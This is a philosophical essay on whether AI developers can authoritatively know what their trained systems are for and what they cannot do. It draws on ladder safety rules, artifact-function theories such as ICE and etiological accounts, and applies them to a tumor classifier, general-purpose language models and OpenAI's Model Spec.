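# Whether developers can authoritatively know the functions and limits of trained AI systems

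## Artifacts, trained models and three kinds of authority

People usually rely on the maker of a thing to tell them what it is for and what it can't do. Philosophers who study artifacts have tried to explain why the maker's word should count. This is harder to explain for AI systems, because the companies that build them don't write most of their abilities line by line. This section starts with an ordinary artifact, a ladder.

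A ladder manufacturer makes one claim about its product's purpose, that it is for climbing, and another about its strength, that it will hold 300 pounds. Buyers believe both, mostly without thinking about it, and American law expects employers to act on both. *Ladders*, a construction rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, prohibits using a ladder for any purpose other than the one its designers intended, or loading it beyond the manufacturer's rated capacity.

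There are different reasons to believe the two claims. If the manufacturer says that the ladder isn't meant to serve as a gangway, there is little to check, because the company presumably knows what it set out to make. The Washington Administrative Code's *Designed use* (2023) prohibits eight uses, including as a lever, gangway or scaffold plank, "unless specifically recommended by the manufacturer." So the manufacturer can make a forbidden use a proper one by recommending it in the manual, without any change to the ladder.

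The manual can't do that for the 300 pounds. The OSHA rule requires strength to be determined by putting weight on the ladder. The ladder must hold at least four times the maximum intended load without failing (3.3 times for one extra-heavy-duty type), and a leaning ladder must do so when set at 75½ degrees from the horizontal.

### Artifacts

In the standard philosophical definition, an artifact is an object that someone intentionally makes for a purpose, such as a ladder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* breaks this definition into three conditions. The making must be intentional, which excludes the shavings a woodcarver produces while carving. It must modify some material, which excludes a stick that someone picks up and throws. And the maker must want the result for a purpose, which excludes the scraps left when someone deliberately tears up a sheet of paper for no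 reason.

The line between artifacts and other things is blurry. Under the standard definition, a path that people wear by walking every day from the kitchen to the vegetable garden is an artifact only if they meant to make it. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concluded from cases like this that nobody can usefully define "artifact" as a theoretical term.

Trained AI systems don't seem to be borderline cases of artifacts. Companies make them intentionally, modify something in the process, and want the result for a purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes software among its candidates for artifacts. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) treats AI systems as artifacts and sorts them by "techno-function," the technical capability that designers intend a system to fulfill, such as predicting a person's credit risk score.

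The three conditions apply only to whole objects. They exclude the wood shavings, but they do not determine how to classify an unintended feature of an intended object, and a trained model may have a great many such features.

### Function, capability and limit

The function of a thing is what it is supposed to do, as opposed to everything it happens to do. The function of a flathead screwdriver is to drive screws. A capability is something a thing can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone intended it. The same screwdriver can also lever the lid off a paint can.

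The screwdriver example comes from *Capabilities* by Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues (2024), who want a common vocabulary for databases that record what people and machines can do. They distinguish abilities from roles by asking whether gaining or losing one requires a physical change. A piece of steel can't lose its ability to cut softer metals without changing physically, but an assistant professor gets tenure when somebody signs a document, and her body doesn't have to change.

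A capability can also exist without anyone knowing about it. According to Beverley and colleagues, FedEx had been providing logistics services for years before it noticed that it had a separate logistics capability it could sell.

Their vocabulary is awkward on one point. They count every function as a capability, so a heater that is broken beyond repair no longer has the function of heating. But then it's hard to say that the heater is malfunctioning, since a malfunction is a failure to do what a thing is supposed to do. It is simpler to say that a thing can lose the capability and keep the function. People return a can opener that can't open cans because it is still supposed to open them.

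A limit is something a thing cannot do, or cannot do reliably, under stated conditions. For *Stepping It Up* (2025), a product survey by the Ladder Association, a British trade body, a laboratory tested the strength of a 3.2-meter telescopic ladder. The test should have gone up to 229 kilograms, but the ladder buckled at 130.6 kilograms.

Where a system's limit lies depends on what "reliably" and "under stated conditions" mean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, says the best software-writing systems of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of just over two hours, but four times in five only when tasks were cut to about 25 minutes. Both figures correctly describe those systems' limit, at different levels of reliability. Newer systems do far better, so a stated limit also needs a date and a version.

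### How developers train a model

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Every connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Software converts text into numbers, the network multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and software converts the results back into text. Engineers call the arrangement of units and connections the architecture. Most leading models use the transformer, an architecture with an "attention" mechanism that gives more influence to the relevant parts of the input.

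With random weights, a network of this kind produces garbage. Training is the search for better weights, and it needs data and an objective, which is a way of scoring how wrong an output is. For a language model the first objective is usually to predict the next piece of text. Suppose the next word in some document is "ladder," and the network had given that word a probability of *p*. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, which comes to about 2.3 if *p* was 0.1 and about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, which way the penalty slopes, and moves the weight a little way downhill:

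new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty)

The model then repeats this process with billions or trillions of examples, in a stage called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

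The next stage is post-training, which consists mainly of fine-tuning. Developers may train the model further on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others based on human preferences or, in mathematics and code, on whether the answer passes a check. They typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

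Finally, developers build a system around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. A claim about what "the AI" can do may be true of one and false of the other. Beverley and colleagues would say that only the hardware running an algorithm has capabilities, not the algorithm itself.

People make choices all the way through this process. They pick the architecture, the objective and the step size. They collect the data, filter out duplicates and harmful material, and decide what counts as a good answer in fine-tuning. They choose the tests and decide when to stop. What nobody writes is the weights, or the patterns that the weights add up to. In an image model the first layers often come to respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces, though no engineer coded an edge detector. OpenAI's *Understanding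 neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has the division of labor in one line: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." (How well anyone can read the finished weights is a further matter.)

Developers choose how to train a model but don't write its behavior directly. This alone doesn't set AI apart, because a ladder maker also determines a ladder's strength indirectly, by choosing an alloy and a wall thickness. But engineers have well-tested ways of calculating strength from those choices, while the behavior that results from training choices can surprise the developers who made them.

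In 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chat transcripts in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. They then tested it in a different setting, where it faced a dilemma itself while operating software tools on its own. The rate of misbehavior on that test fell to zero. The researchers had picked every transcript but still called the result surprising, because the training data contained only conversation.

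### Three kinds of authority

A maker has at least three kinds of authority about its product. They are easy to mistake for one when a good company sells a good ladder, because a single label covers everything a buyer wants to know.

Constitutive authority is the standing to make something so by declaring or intending it. The person who signs a professor's tenure letter has it, for example. The philosopher John Searle pointed to money as a large-scale case, since gold ingots and bitcoin serve as money only because people collectively accept them as such. A ladder maker appears to have constitutive authority over what the ladder is for, although philosophers disagree about whether a thing's function depends on its designer's intentions, its history or how it actually works.

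US regulators go by what a tool was designed for. *OSHA*, a report in the trade magazine Safety+Health, describes a letter from OSHA about people who lean a stepladder against a wall like a straight ladder. This breaks the rule unless the designers meant the stepladder to be used that way. The official who wrote the letter gave a second reason, that the rungs would probably not be level, which could be checked with a spirit level without asking what the designers meant.

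Epistemic authority means being better placed than others to know whether something is true. A manufacturer that has loaded its ladders until they broke has epistemic authority about their strength, but it would have much less if it had only made them.

The Ladder Association anonymously bought 18 telescopic ladders and sent them for testing. Ten were Amazon's best sellers, and the rest came from eBay and two hardware retailers. Fourteen failed the strength test. Ten of those buckled under load, including four at or below 150 kilograms, the maximum total load for a ladder under the European standard, EN 131. By the association's count, twelve of the fourteen carried false claims that they met the standard.

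The association's members compete with these sellers, so it isn't neutral, and 18 popular products aren't a random sample of the market. But a buckled ladder is hard to misrepresent. The makers could still be trusted that the fourteen ladders were meant for climbing, even though the labels were no guide to how strong the ladders were.

The third kind is institutional authority, which is the right, by law or agreement, to declare something that others are entitled to rely on. The maker can hold this authority, as when the government requires employers to stay within the "manufacturer's rated capacity". It can also belong to someone else. For example, manufacturers who join the Ladder Association must have an outside certification body approve their ladders and keep checking them.

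*Modifying a ladder for loads in excess of manufacturer's rated capacity* (OSHA, 1993) is the US agency's reply to a question about ladder capacity from a union local in Minneapolis. J. J. Keller (2026), a publisher of compliance guides, quotes the key sentence. OSHA would accept a modified ladder if a registered professional engineer certified that it could support 3.3 times the intended load and if workers used it as the certificate specified. The certifying engineer didn't design or build the ladder.

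Institutional authority can also stop short of a ladder's actual strength. A few years later someone wrote to the agency on behalf of workers who weigh more than 300 pounds. OSHA (1998) replied that employers were free to buy or build stronger ladders, but that the latest national standards had ratings and test procedures only up to 300 pounds. So an employer could own a ladder that would safely hold a 400-pound worker, and know that it would, without finding a rating in those standards to confirm it.

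Even an ordinary load rating combines a physical fact with someone's decision about the safety margin. If a ladder can hold at most 1,200 pounds, a fourfold margin allows a rating of 300 pounds, while a margin of 3.3 allows the same ladder a rating of about 360. Issuing a certificate makes the ladder certified, but it doesn't change how much weight the ladder can hold.

Like the manufacturer, an AI developer says what its system is for. It may also say that the system can't do certain things, such as give a novice real help in building a weapon. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company intends its model Claude to behave, includes a promise to be open about where the model's behavior departs from those intentions. That promise makes sense only if the behavior can differ from the intentions and someone has to examine the behavior to find out.

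Whether developers can authoritatively know the functions and limits of the systems they train therefore divides into three questions. Can a developer settle what a trained system is for by intending or declaring it, as the ladder maker seems to? Is the developer better placed than anyone else to know what the system can and cannot do, given that nobody wrote the weights? And who is entitled to certify that a system cannot do something, so that customers, regulators and people who never chose to use it may rely on the certificate?

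## Functions fixed by the designer's intention or plan of use

A ladder maker has authority over what a ladder is for, and the simplest explanation is that a thing's function is whatever its designer intends it to do. If that's right, AI developers have the same authority, since they also intend their systems to do something. But philosophers have added conditions, including that the designer must have good grounds for believing the thing will work. Developers can meet this condition much more easily for some AI systems than for others.

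### Intention alone

The philosopher Karen Neander stated a very pure form of this view in 1991. A bird's wing is for flying because natural selection favored wings for that effect over a very long time, but an artifact needs no such history. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Neander requires only that the designer choose the artifact for an effect the designer "believes or hopes" it will have. So someone who designs a hammer gives it a function immediately, as does someone who uses the heel of a shoe to drive in a nail.

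In 1995, John Searle called functions of this kind "agentive," in contrast to the functions of hearts and wings. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 2007 that artifacts can't exist without beings who have intentions. If a cosmic ray struck a sheet of scrap metal and turned it red with white lettering, the result would not be a stop sign. Her account is stricter than Neander's, since it requires the maker of a stop sign to understand what stop signs do, know how to make one, and be reasonably successful at it.

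The pure view easily explains how a chat assistant's function can differ from its first training objective. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text, but companies don't release chat assistants for that purpose, and people don't buy them for it. If intentions fix functions, the assistant's function is to assist people, however the developer trained it.

If a designer's intention is enough to fix a function, functions are too easy to assign. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The designer's intention is sincere, but the result is not a spacecraft. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, describe an engineer who designs a laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and partly to win her company a share of the market. If whatever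 she intends is a function of the saw, then proving her skill is one of its functions.

### Use plans and the ICE theory

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, philosophers at Dutch technical universities, tried to fix this by starting from what users do. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of actions involving an artifact by which a user can reach a goal. The plan for a blow-dryer is to plug it in, switch it on, move it around while rubbing your hair, switch it off, and put it away. Only some of the order matters. You can unplug the dryer before switching it off, but not before your hair is dry.

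On this account, a designer's main product is a plan of use. The designer starts from a goal that users have, settles on the closest achievable version of it, and works out a series of actions that would get them there. If the plan needs an object that doesn't exist yet, the designer describes one and checks that it fits the plan. The designer then tells people the plan and watches whether they reach the goal. Telling people what a thing is for is rarely enough. Vermaas and Houkes point out that nobody would hand a nuclear power station to a new crew and tell them only that it produces electricity.

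Their theory of function builds on the plan. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *The ICE-function theory*, explain that it combines elements of intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories, which is where the three letters come from. The "evolution" consists of people passing a plan on to one another. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, give a compact definition. A person justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ as a function to a thing *x*, relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A* (the evidence or explanation she relies on), if and only if she meets three conditions:

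- **I.** She believes that *x* can φ, and that *p* achieves its goals partly because *x* can φ.
- **C.** She can use *A* to justify both of these beliefs.
- **E.** Either she has passed *p* on to others and vouched for the beliefs, or she has received *p* from others along with word that its designer holds them.

An older wording of condition E, which De Ridder quotes, also requires that the people who developed the plan selected *x* for its capacity to φ.

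Under this definition, neither proving the engineer's skill nor spreading sawdust is a function of the saw. Proving her skill isn't a physical capacity of the saw or the goal of any plan she gives to carpenters. Spreading sawdust is a physical capacity, but no plan for using saws has it as a goal.

The definition covers when someone is justified in ascribing a function, and a justified ascription can still be mistaken. De Ridder gives the example of a phone from which a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone. Its owner still has every reason to think that it can carry a conversation, so she can ascribe that function to it. Once she discovers the joke, she no longer believes this, and condition I fails. De Ridder therefore amends the condition to require only that she believe the phone has *or should have* the capacity.

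Most phone owners couldn't explain how a phone works. Their account *A* is what somebody told them or what the packaging showed. De Ridder argues that this is enough as long as designers are generally competent, meaning they tend to understand how their products work, build them with skill and describe them truthfully. The law supports this by penalizing designers who fall short. If your car won't start, you can insist that it should, because competent engineers built it for driving. You have much less of a complaint if you've been driving a child around to get them to sleep and one night they stay awake.

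The same theory separates proper use from rational use. Proper use follows a plan that society recognizes, typically because acknowledged designers made it. Rational use follows a plan that makes sense as a way to reach the user's goal. Using a blow-dryer's hum to soothe a baby is improper but rational, while using a blow-dryer in the shower is neither proper nor rational. Vermaas and Houkes write that people who follow the official plan can only hope it is as effective and safe as the designers think.

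### Prototypes, talismans and flowerpots

Three stock examples show where the two theories differ. In the first, an inventor builds a can opener on a new principle and finds that it can't open cans. On Neander's view, it is still for opening cans. That seems right, and even Ruth Millikan, whose theory otherwise bases function on a thing's history, appeals to the inventor's intention here. Under the ICE theory, the answer depends on what evidence the inventor had. If she had done the calculations and tested the parts, she was justified in ascribing the function before the trial, whereas the matchstick designer never was.

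The case is less clear after the trial. If a bad weld caused the failure, De Ridder's amendment covers it, because the opener would have worked with a good weld. But if the principle itself was wrong, it is hard to see what "should have the capacity" could rest on except the inventor's intention that it work, which brings back the pure intention view. Oddly, an inventor who never tells anyone how to use the device hasn't met condition E, however well the device works.

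A fertility talisman has no effect on fertility, but ensuring fertility seems to be its function. Neander's view easily accounts for this, since the maker believes in the effect. Theories that tie function to past success, such as Beth Preston's, have difficulty accounting for it. So does the ICE theory, because the talisman fails condition C. The makers believe in the talisman (condition I) and have passed on a plan for using it (condition E), but the account behind their belief doesn't meet normal standards of evidence, as C requires. A museum curator can report that people ascribed the function to the talisman without ascribing it herself. A company that sold a medical AI system it had never tested would be in much the same position as the talisman's makers, meeting I and E but not C.

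On Neander's view, a dinner plate gains a new function as soon as someone chooses it to go under a potted plant. It is then difficult to say why the plate is still *properly* for holding food, since people intended both uses. The ICE theory can point to the plan that society recognizes, and it allows that recognition to change. Aspirin tablets were for killing pain, and then doctors developed a second plan, a low daily dose to prevent blood clots. Both uses are now proper, though Houkes and Vermaas stress that the tablet is the same. Krohs and Zimmer (2023), in *Do ecosystems have functions?*, even say that a person with a rational plan for using a stapler as a paperweight might have redesigned it.

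I think the ICE theory handles plates and matchsticks better than intention alone does, but handles talismans worse. It also requires evidence, which is an advantage when applied to AI systems because the question is whether a developer's word is reliable.

### A tumor classifier

Suppose a company trains a neural network on scans that radiologists have labeled, and sells it to hospitals to flag likely tumors. The network scores each scan from 0 to 1. Under the use plan, the hospital takes a scan on one of the listed machines, sends it to the software, and moves any scan scoring above 0.7 to the front of the queue, where a radiologist looks at it and decides.

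Under condition I, the company must believe that the network can tell scans with tumors from scans without them, and that hospitals that follow the plan find tumors sooner partly because of this capacity. These beliefs need different evidence. Suppose the network catches 90 percent of tumors and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy scans, and that 50 scans in every 10,000 show a tumor. It will flag 45 of the 50 scans with tumors and 995 of the 9,950 healthy ones, so only about one flag in 23 is right. The network clearly has the capacity, but the plan's success depends on whether radiologists keep taking flags seriously when nearly all of them are false alarms, and the company can't find that out by testing on stored scans.

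The company has test results for condition C. Suppose it kept 200 tumor scans out of training and the network flagged 180 of them, or 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 85 to 93 percent. De Ridder allows this kind of evidence. He says that an explanation of how a thing works is very good evidence that it can work, but that other kinds of evidence will do, and that engineers often combine explanations with experience from prototypes.

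Still, the ladder maker can calculate strength from a design, and the company has no such method for its network. She also knows that a ladder that holds 1,200 pounds will hold 300, whereas nobody knows how to rank scans so that success on a harder one guarantees success on an easier one. A network that catches a faint tumor may miss an obvious one, and the confidence interval applies only to new scans that resemble the ones in the test. *Transparency as design publicity* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2020) mentions hospital data from Brazil and Japan as a case where performance in one setting may be a poor guide to performance in another.

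One advantage of the classifier over the ladder is that every hospital can run exactly the same weights, while two ladders from one factory may differ in their welds. The scans still vary, but the company can deal with much of that variation by writing a narrow plan of use that covers only particular machines, adult patients and one part of the body. Test results can then largely replace the physical understanding that a ladder's designer relies on, because the plan keeps use close to the test conditions.

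Condition E is easily met. The company probably trained several networks and kept the one that was best at finding tumors, which is literally selection for a capacity. It then communicates the plan through manuals and training sessions. Vermaas and Houkes thought their analysis might suit software less well than household products, because software designers focus more on making something that performs a function than on planning how it will be used. That worry has little force here, since a flag is useless to a hospital whose staff don't know what to do about it.

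### A general-purpose language model

A general-purpose language model fits the theory much less well, even before condition I is applied. A function is relative to a use plan, and the developer of such a model releases it with few definite plans. Houkes and Vermaas noticed a milder version of this problem in 2009, when cell phones were gaining new features every year. They wrote that such devices have a role in many definite plans "or none clearly."

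In a single very general plan, the user would describe a task to the model, read the reply and check it. This plan meets condition E, because the developer has communicated it. It fails condition I, because the corresponding capacity is something like "does whatever task the user describes," and no sensible developer believes that its model has that capacity. No set of tests could justify such a belief either, because the tasks have nothing in common except that somebody might ask for them.

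The alternative is to identify functions task by task. For writing code or translating from French, the developer may well have run tests, published the results and shown people how to get good answers. These tasks then meet every condition the theory sets for a function, and the case looks like the tumor classifier's. That leaves the uses the developer never tested or thought of.

Suppose a hotel manager writes a page of instructions that gets the model to sort guests' complaints by urgency. She believes that the model can do this and that sorting will help her staff answer serious complaints faster (condition I). She has tried it on 200 old complaints, compared the results with her own ranking, and seen replies go out faster in a two-week trial (C). She gives the instructions to the night staff and says that they work (E). She has met all three conditions, and the developer only supplied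 the model.

This makes the manager a designer, because Vermaas and Houkes count anyone who develops a use plan and communicates it to others as a designer, whether or not they create a new object. They distinguish professional redesign, which draws on technical knowledge and systematic experience, from innovative use, which draws on everyday knowledge, but they count the innovative user as a designer too. By this standard, the people who told others that models answer better when asked to work step by step were also designers.

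Writing a prompt isn't enough by itself. Someone who types a request and reads the answer is carrying out a plan but hasn't given one to anybody. Krohs and Zimmer observe that the user of a heating system may set its goal by adjusting the thermostat, and typing a request is a bit like that. Even if the prompt communicates a plan to the model, the model doesn't count as the plan's recipient, because in this theory the recipient is the person who will use the artifact to reach a goal, and here the model is the artifact.

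If users can be designers, they take over authority over function from the developer, along with the burden of justification. De Ridder trusted designers because competent ones have true beliefs about what their products can do. The developer has no beliefs about sorting complaints in this hotel, so the night staff are relying on the manager, who may have tested her plan carefully or may have glanced at three examples. The developer can still make a use improper by prohibiting it in its terms of service, but permitting an untested use doesn't make it reliable.

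### The Model Spec as a declared function

Some developers of general-purpose models publish a description of how the model should behave, whatever people use it for. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes as "our public description of how we want our models to behave." OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and grouped the guidance under five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, respect people's agency, and act with care.

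OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as foundational. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers who build on the models direct particular applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. So the models' declared function is largely to serve goals that other people will supply later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI as saying that a model's abilities matter most "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate." OpenAI therefore intends its models for uses it hasn't thought of, which is an unusual intention compared with those of people who make ordinary tools such as ladders.

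A declaration like this does settle some questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a public target helps people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature. The Spec also sets whose instructions take priority. Developers and users can't override its hard rules, but they can override its defaults, such as those on tone. A user can even override the default of objectivity by explicitly asking.

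OpenAI can change these standings by editing the text, just as a ladder maker can change the standing of a use by recommending its ladder as a gangway. In the October revision, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, which they can. The change may make little practical difference. But on paper, a model that ignored side effects at a user's explicit request would have been breaking a hard rule on October 28 and following a permitted instruction on October 29, with the same weights.

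OpenAI also separates its own aims from its models' functions, much as Vermaas and Houkes did with the saw. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

Whether a model behaves as declared is a question of fact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully match the Spec. It calls the Spec a target, usually set zero to three months ahead, and gives four reasons for the mismatch. Training may lag behind the latest text. Training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with the Spec. Training can't cover every situation users will bring. And a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Of these problems, only the lag is the sort that goes away with time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based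 on Reuters, reports that OpenAI repeated in October that current models don't yet fully reflect the revised text.

The Spec therefore fits the ICE theory awkwardly. OpenAI has communicated it widely and says that its main audience is human. But condition I requires a belief that the model has the capacity, and OpenAI says that its models don't fully have it. De Ridder's amendment allows the company to say that they *should* have it. This claim rests partly on evidence, since OpenAI tests its models against the Spec and reports that compliance has improved from one model to the next. Where the tests show a gap, the claim rests on what OpenAI wants. A declared function for a general-purpose model therefore lies somewhere between the ICE theory and Neander's.

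Another weakness of the declaration as a standard is that a developer can revise it after the fact so that a bug counts as intended behavior. When training has taught a model something inconsistent with the Spec, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec" until the two agree. Changing the Spec may often be right, because people sometimes find that a product's accidental behavior is better than what they had planned. But an outsider who wants to know whether a model did what it was supposed to do then needs the version of the Spec in force at the time.

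### Publishing the design

Loi and colleagues propose "design publicity," which would require developers to publish both what they intend a system to do and how well they have achieved it, with enough detail about the design for the public to judge whether using the system is justified. They were dissatisfied with explanations of single decisions. Telling a rejected applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan may help her, but it doesn't tell anyone whether income is a good basis for lending.

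It has four parts. For the tumor classifier, the company would state the goal, such as finding tumors early without flooding radiologists with false alarms (value transparency). It would explain how it turned that goal into something a computer can measure (translation transparency). It would report how well the network did, on which data and by what test (performance transparency). It would also show that hospitals apply the same rule to every patient, and it would announce any retraining (consistency transparency).

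A good deal can go wrong in the translation step even if no one has bad intentions. The company wants to find tumors, but it trained the network to agree with radiologists' labels, which is a different goal whenever the radiologists were wrong. By flagging at 0.7, it has also decided how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumor. Loi and colleagues make the same point with face recognition at a stadium. If the vendor trains its system only to maximize the share of correct decisions, it treats letting in a terrorist as no worse than turning away a fan. Security experts might well object, but they can do so only if the vendor publishes the choice.

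Under design publicity, the company can declare the goal and its translation because it chose both, but it needs measurements and records to establish the performance and the consistency.

This approach works less well for general-purpose models. Loi and colleagues think that the designer and the deployer should have the same goal, and they see a problem for accountability when they don't. With a language model, the two goals usually differ. OpenAI wanted a model that is faithful to people's intentions, while the hotel manager wants urgent complaints answered first. She, rather than OpenAI, would have to publish that goal, her definition of "urgent" and the results on her 200 complaints. OpenAI also meets this standard only in part. It is very open about its values and publishes some test results, but it deliberately keeps training details out of the Spec, and there is no single agreed way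 to quantify "faithfulness to human intent".

Even complete design publicity would describe performance only in relation to the declared goal. A hospital could know what the classifier is for and how often it succeeds without knowing what else the network can pick out from a scan. The ICE conditions have the same gap, since a designer can meet all of them for one capacity without looking for others. *Engineering, science and biology*, a chapter of Houkes and Vermaas's 2010 book, allows descriptions of what a thing does apart from any plan, which they call functional roles. But these descriptions come from analyzing the thing itself, and a designer who wrote the plan for it would still have to do that analysis.

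So a developer does have authority over what it intends its system to do, at least until someone else makes their own plan for using it. This authority doesn't guarantee that the system can do the job, or that it does nothing else. Houkes and Vermaas note that cars pollute and make noise as well as carrying people, but that only carrying people is their function. The early car makers were right about what their cars were for, but nobody could have learned from this that cars pollute.

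## Functions fixed by selection or by causal role

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but nearly everyone agrees that its function is to pump. Nobody designed the heart, so this function can't come from a designer's intention. Philosophers mainly explain such functions either by a thing's history or by what it does within a larger system, and some have recently applied both explanations to neural networks. If either explanation fits, developers may have to find out what their models are for, much as physiologists had to find out what hearts are for.

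### Hearts, chameleons and plates

Philosophers call the historical explanation of function etiological. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. The thumping sound did not help them, so it is a side effect. A heart that stops is still supposed to pump, because stopping doesn't change its history.

In 1984, Ruth Millikan gave a general version of this theory that also covers artifacts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a thing's direct proper function is the effect that led to its ancestors being reproduced, whether in nature or by people. Plates are for holding food because earlier plates held food and people made more of them for that reason.

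On Millikan's account, a new thing can have a function even though it has no ancestors. Her favorite example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has been before. The shade seems to be for camouflage, but it has no history of camouflaging anything. The mechanism that changes the chameleon's skin color does have a history, and its direct function is to produce colors that match the surroundings. The new brown gets what Millikan calls a derived proper function from that mechanism.

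She treats inventions the same way. Human intentions are also products of evolution, and their direct function is to bring about what the person intends. The inventor's failed can opener therefore has the derived function of opening cans, so a theory based on history gives the same result as Neander's view.

The chameleon example applies to language models because nearly everything a chat assistant writes is new. If the network has the direct function of answering questions, then its reply to a question nobody has asked before has the derived function of answering that question, and can fail at it. The network itself might have both a derived function from the developer's intention and a direct function from training, and the two might not match.

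In 1975, Robert Cummins defined a part's function as the contribution it makes to something a larger system can do, regardless of the part's history. The heart contributes to circulation by pumping. It also contributes to a medical examination by thumping, because the doctor listens for the sound, so thumping is a function relative to the examination. Both functions can be identified without knowing anything about ancestral hearts. However, a stopped heart contributes nothing to circulation, and nothing in Cummins's account implies that it is still supposed to.

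Beth Preston's theory uses both ideas and drops derived functions. A plate has the proper function of holding food because of its history. It has what she calls a system function when it sits under a flowerpot or is used to press water out of tofu. Preston accepts that people have intentions, but argues that they acquire them along with the objects, so that people learn to want to make plates by living among plates, and only someone who lives among both plates and potted plants will think of putting one under the other. On her theory, the failed can opener has no function, since it has no history and does nothing.

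On this view, the first chat assistant had no proper function on the day of its release, whatever its developer intended. Companies have since built many successors, partly because earlier assistants answered questions usefully, so answering questions usefully may have become the proper function of assistants, much as plates acquired theirs. But that depends on why companies kept building them. If the real reason was that people kept paying for subscriptions, their proper function might be to keep subscribers.

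### Training as a selection process

That argument concerns the assistant as a kind of product. A different argument finds the selection inside the training of a single network. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, both use it to argue that the internal states of language models can represent things in the world. On one popular theory, called teleosemantics, a state in a frog's brain represents flies if its function is to carry information about flies. So they first have to show that the internal states of a network have functions, and the argument for that goes roughly like this:

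1. If a process keeps a feature because of some effect the feature had, then producing that effect is the feature's function.
2. The process doesn't have to be natural selection. Learning within one lifetime can do it.
3. Training keeps some settings of a network's weights and abandons others, according to how well they reduce error.
4. So the trained network, along with the patterns inside it that helped, has the function of doing what reduced error.

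The first premise is the etiological theory, and the second is fairly easy to accept. A cyclist who starts to tip steers toward the side she is falling to because this has kept her upright before. It's natural to say that the habit is for staying upright, even though evolution never selected anyone for cycling. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes a list of processes that can fix functions from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. The list includes natural selection, learning from feedback, and whatever helps a single organism to persist.

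Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The usual technical description of training sounds like selection. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a network's architecture as defining a set of possible networks with the same structure but different weights. Training searches this set for the network with the lowest average error on the training examples.

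A story in Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) makes it plausible that this search gives a network its function. A bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number a credit score. The bank shows her the network's weights, but she learns nothing from them. It then explains that the programmers trained the network on millions of old case histories, adjusting its weights to bring its scores closer to those that human assessors had given. The bank adds that the same program, given different training data, could have ended up evaluating people's political affiliation or determining their favorite movies.

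But searching a set of possible networks is not much like natural selection among toads. Toads that were bad at catching flies existed, and many starved, whereas nearly all the networks in the set never exist, because the algorithm starts with one network and keeps changing it.

Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial difference is a related one, that mutations in nature are random, whereas a training algorithm adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They argue that this doesn't matter for function, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear goal, and with it a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

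Suppose a weight is at 0.50, the slope of the penalty there is 2, and the step size is 0.01. The algorithm moves the weight to 0.48. If the slope had been −2, it would have moved the weight to 0.52. So the explanation of why the weight is 0.48 includes the effect on error, which is all the first premise requires. Similarly, a sheep breeder who could order the mutation she wanted, instead of waiting for it to turn up, would still be breeding sheep for wool.

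The randomness objection is weaker still for reinforcement learning. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes a simple version in which a model picks a response at random and gives it more weight if it succeeds. If two responses start with a weight of 1 each, each has a one-in-two chance of being picked. If the first succeeds and gains 1, its chance rises to two in three, and after nine such successes it is ten in eleven. If the weights were numbers of animals, this would be a trait spreading through a population. The comparison suits post-training, where a model tries out replies, better than pretraining, where the algorithm compares the model's predictions with existing text.

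On the etiological theory, an ability that a network acquired in training is not necessarily one of its functions. The training algorithm adjusts an enormous number of weights together, and some behavior may be a by-product of useful changes without ever having reduced the error itself, as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping. Such behavior has no function, however useful or dangerous it turns out to be.

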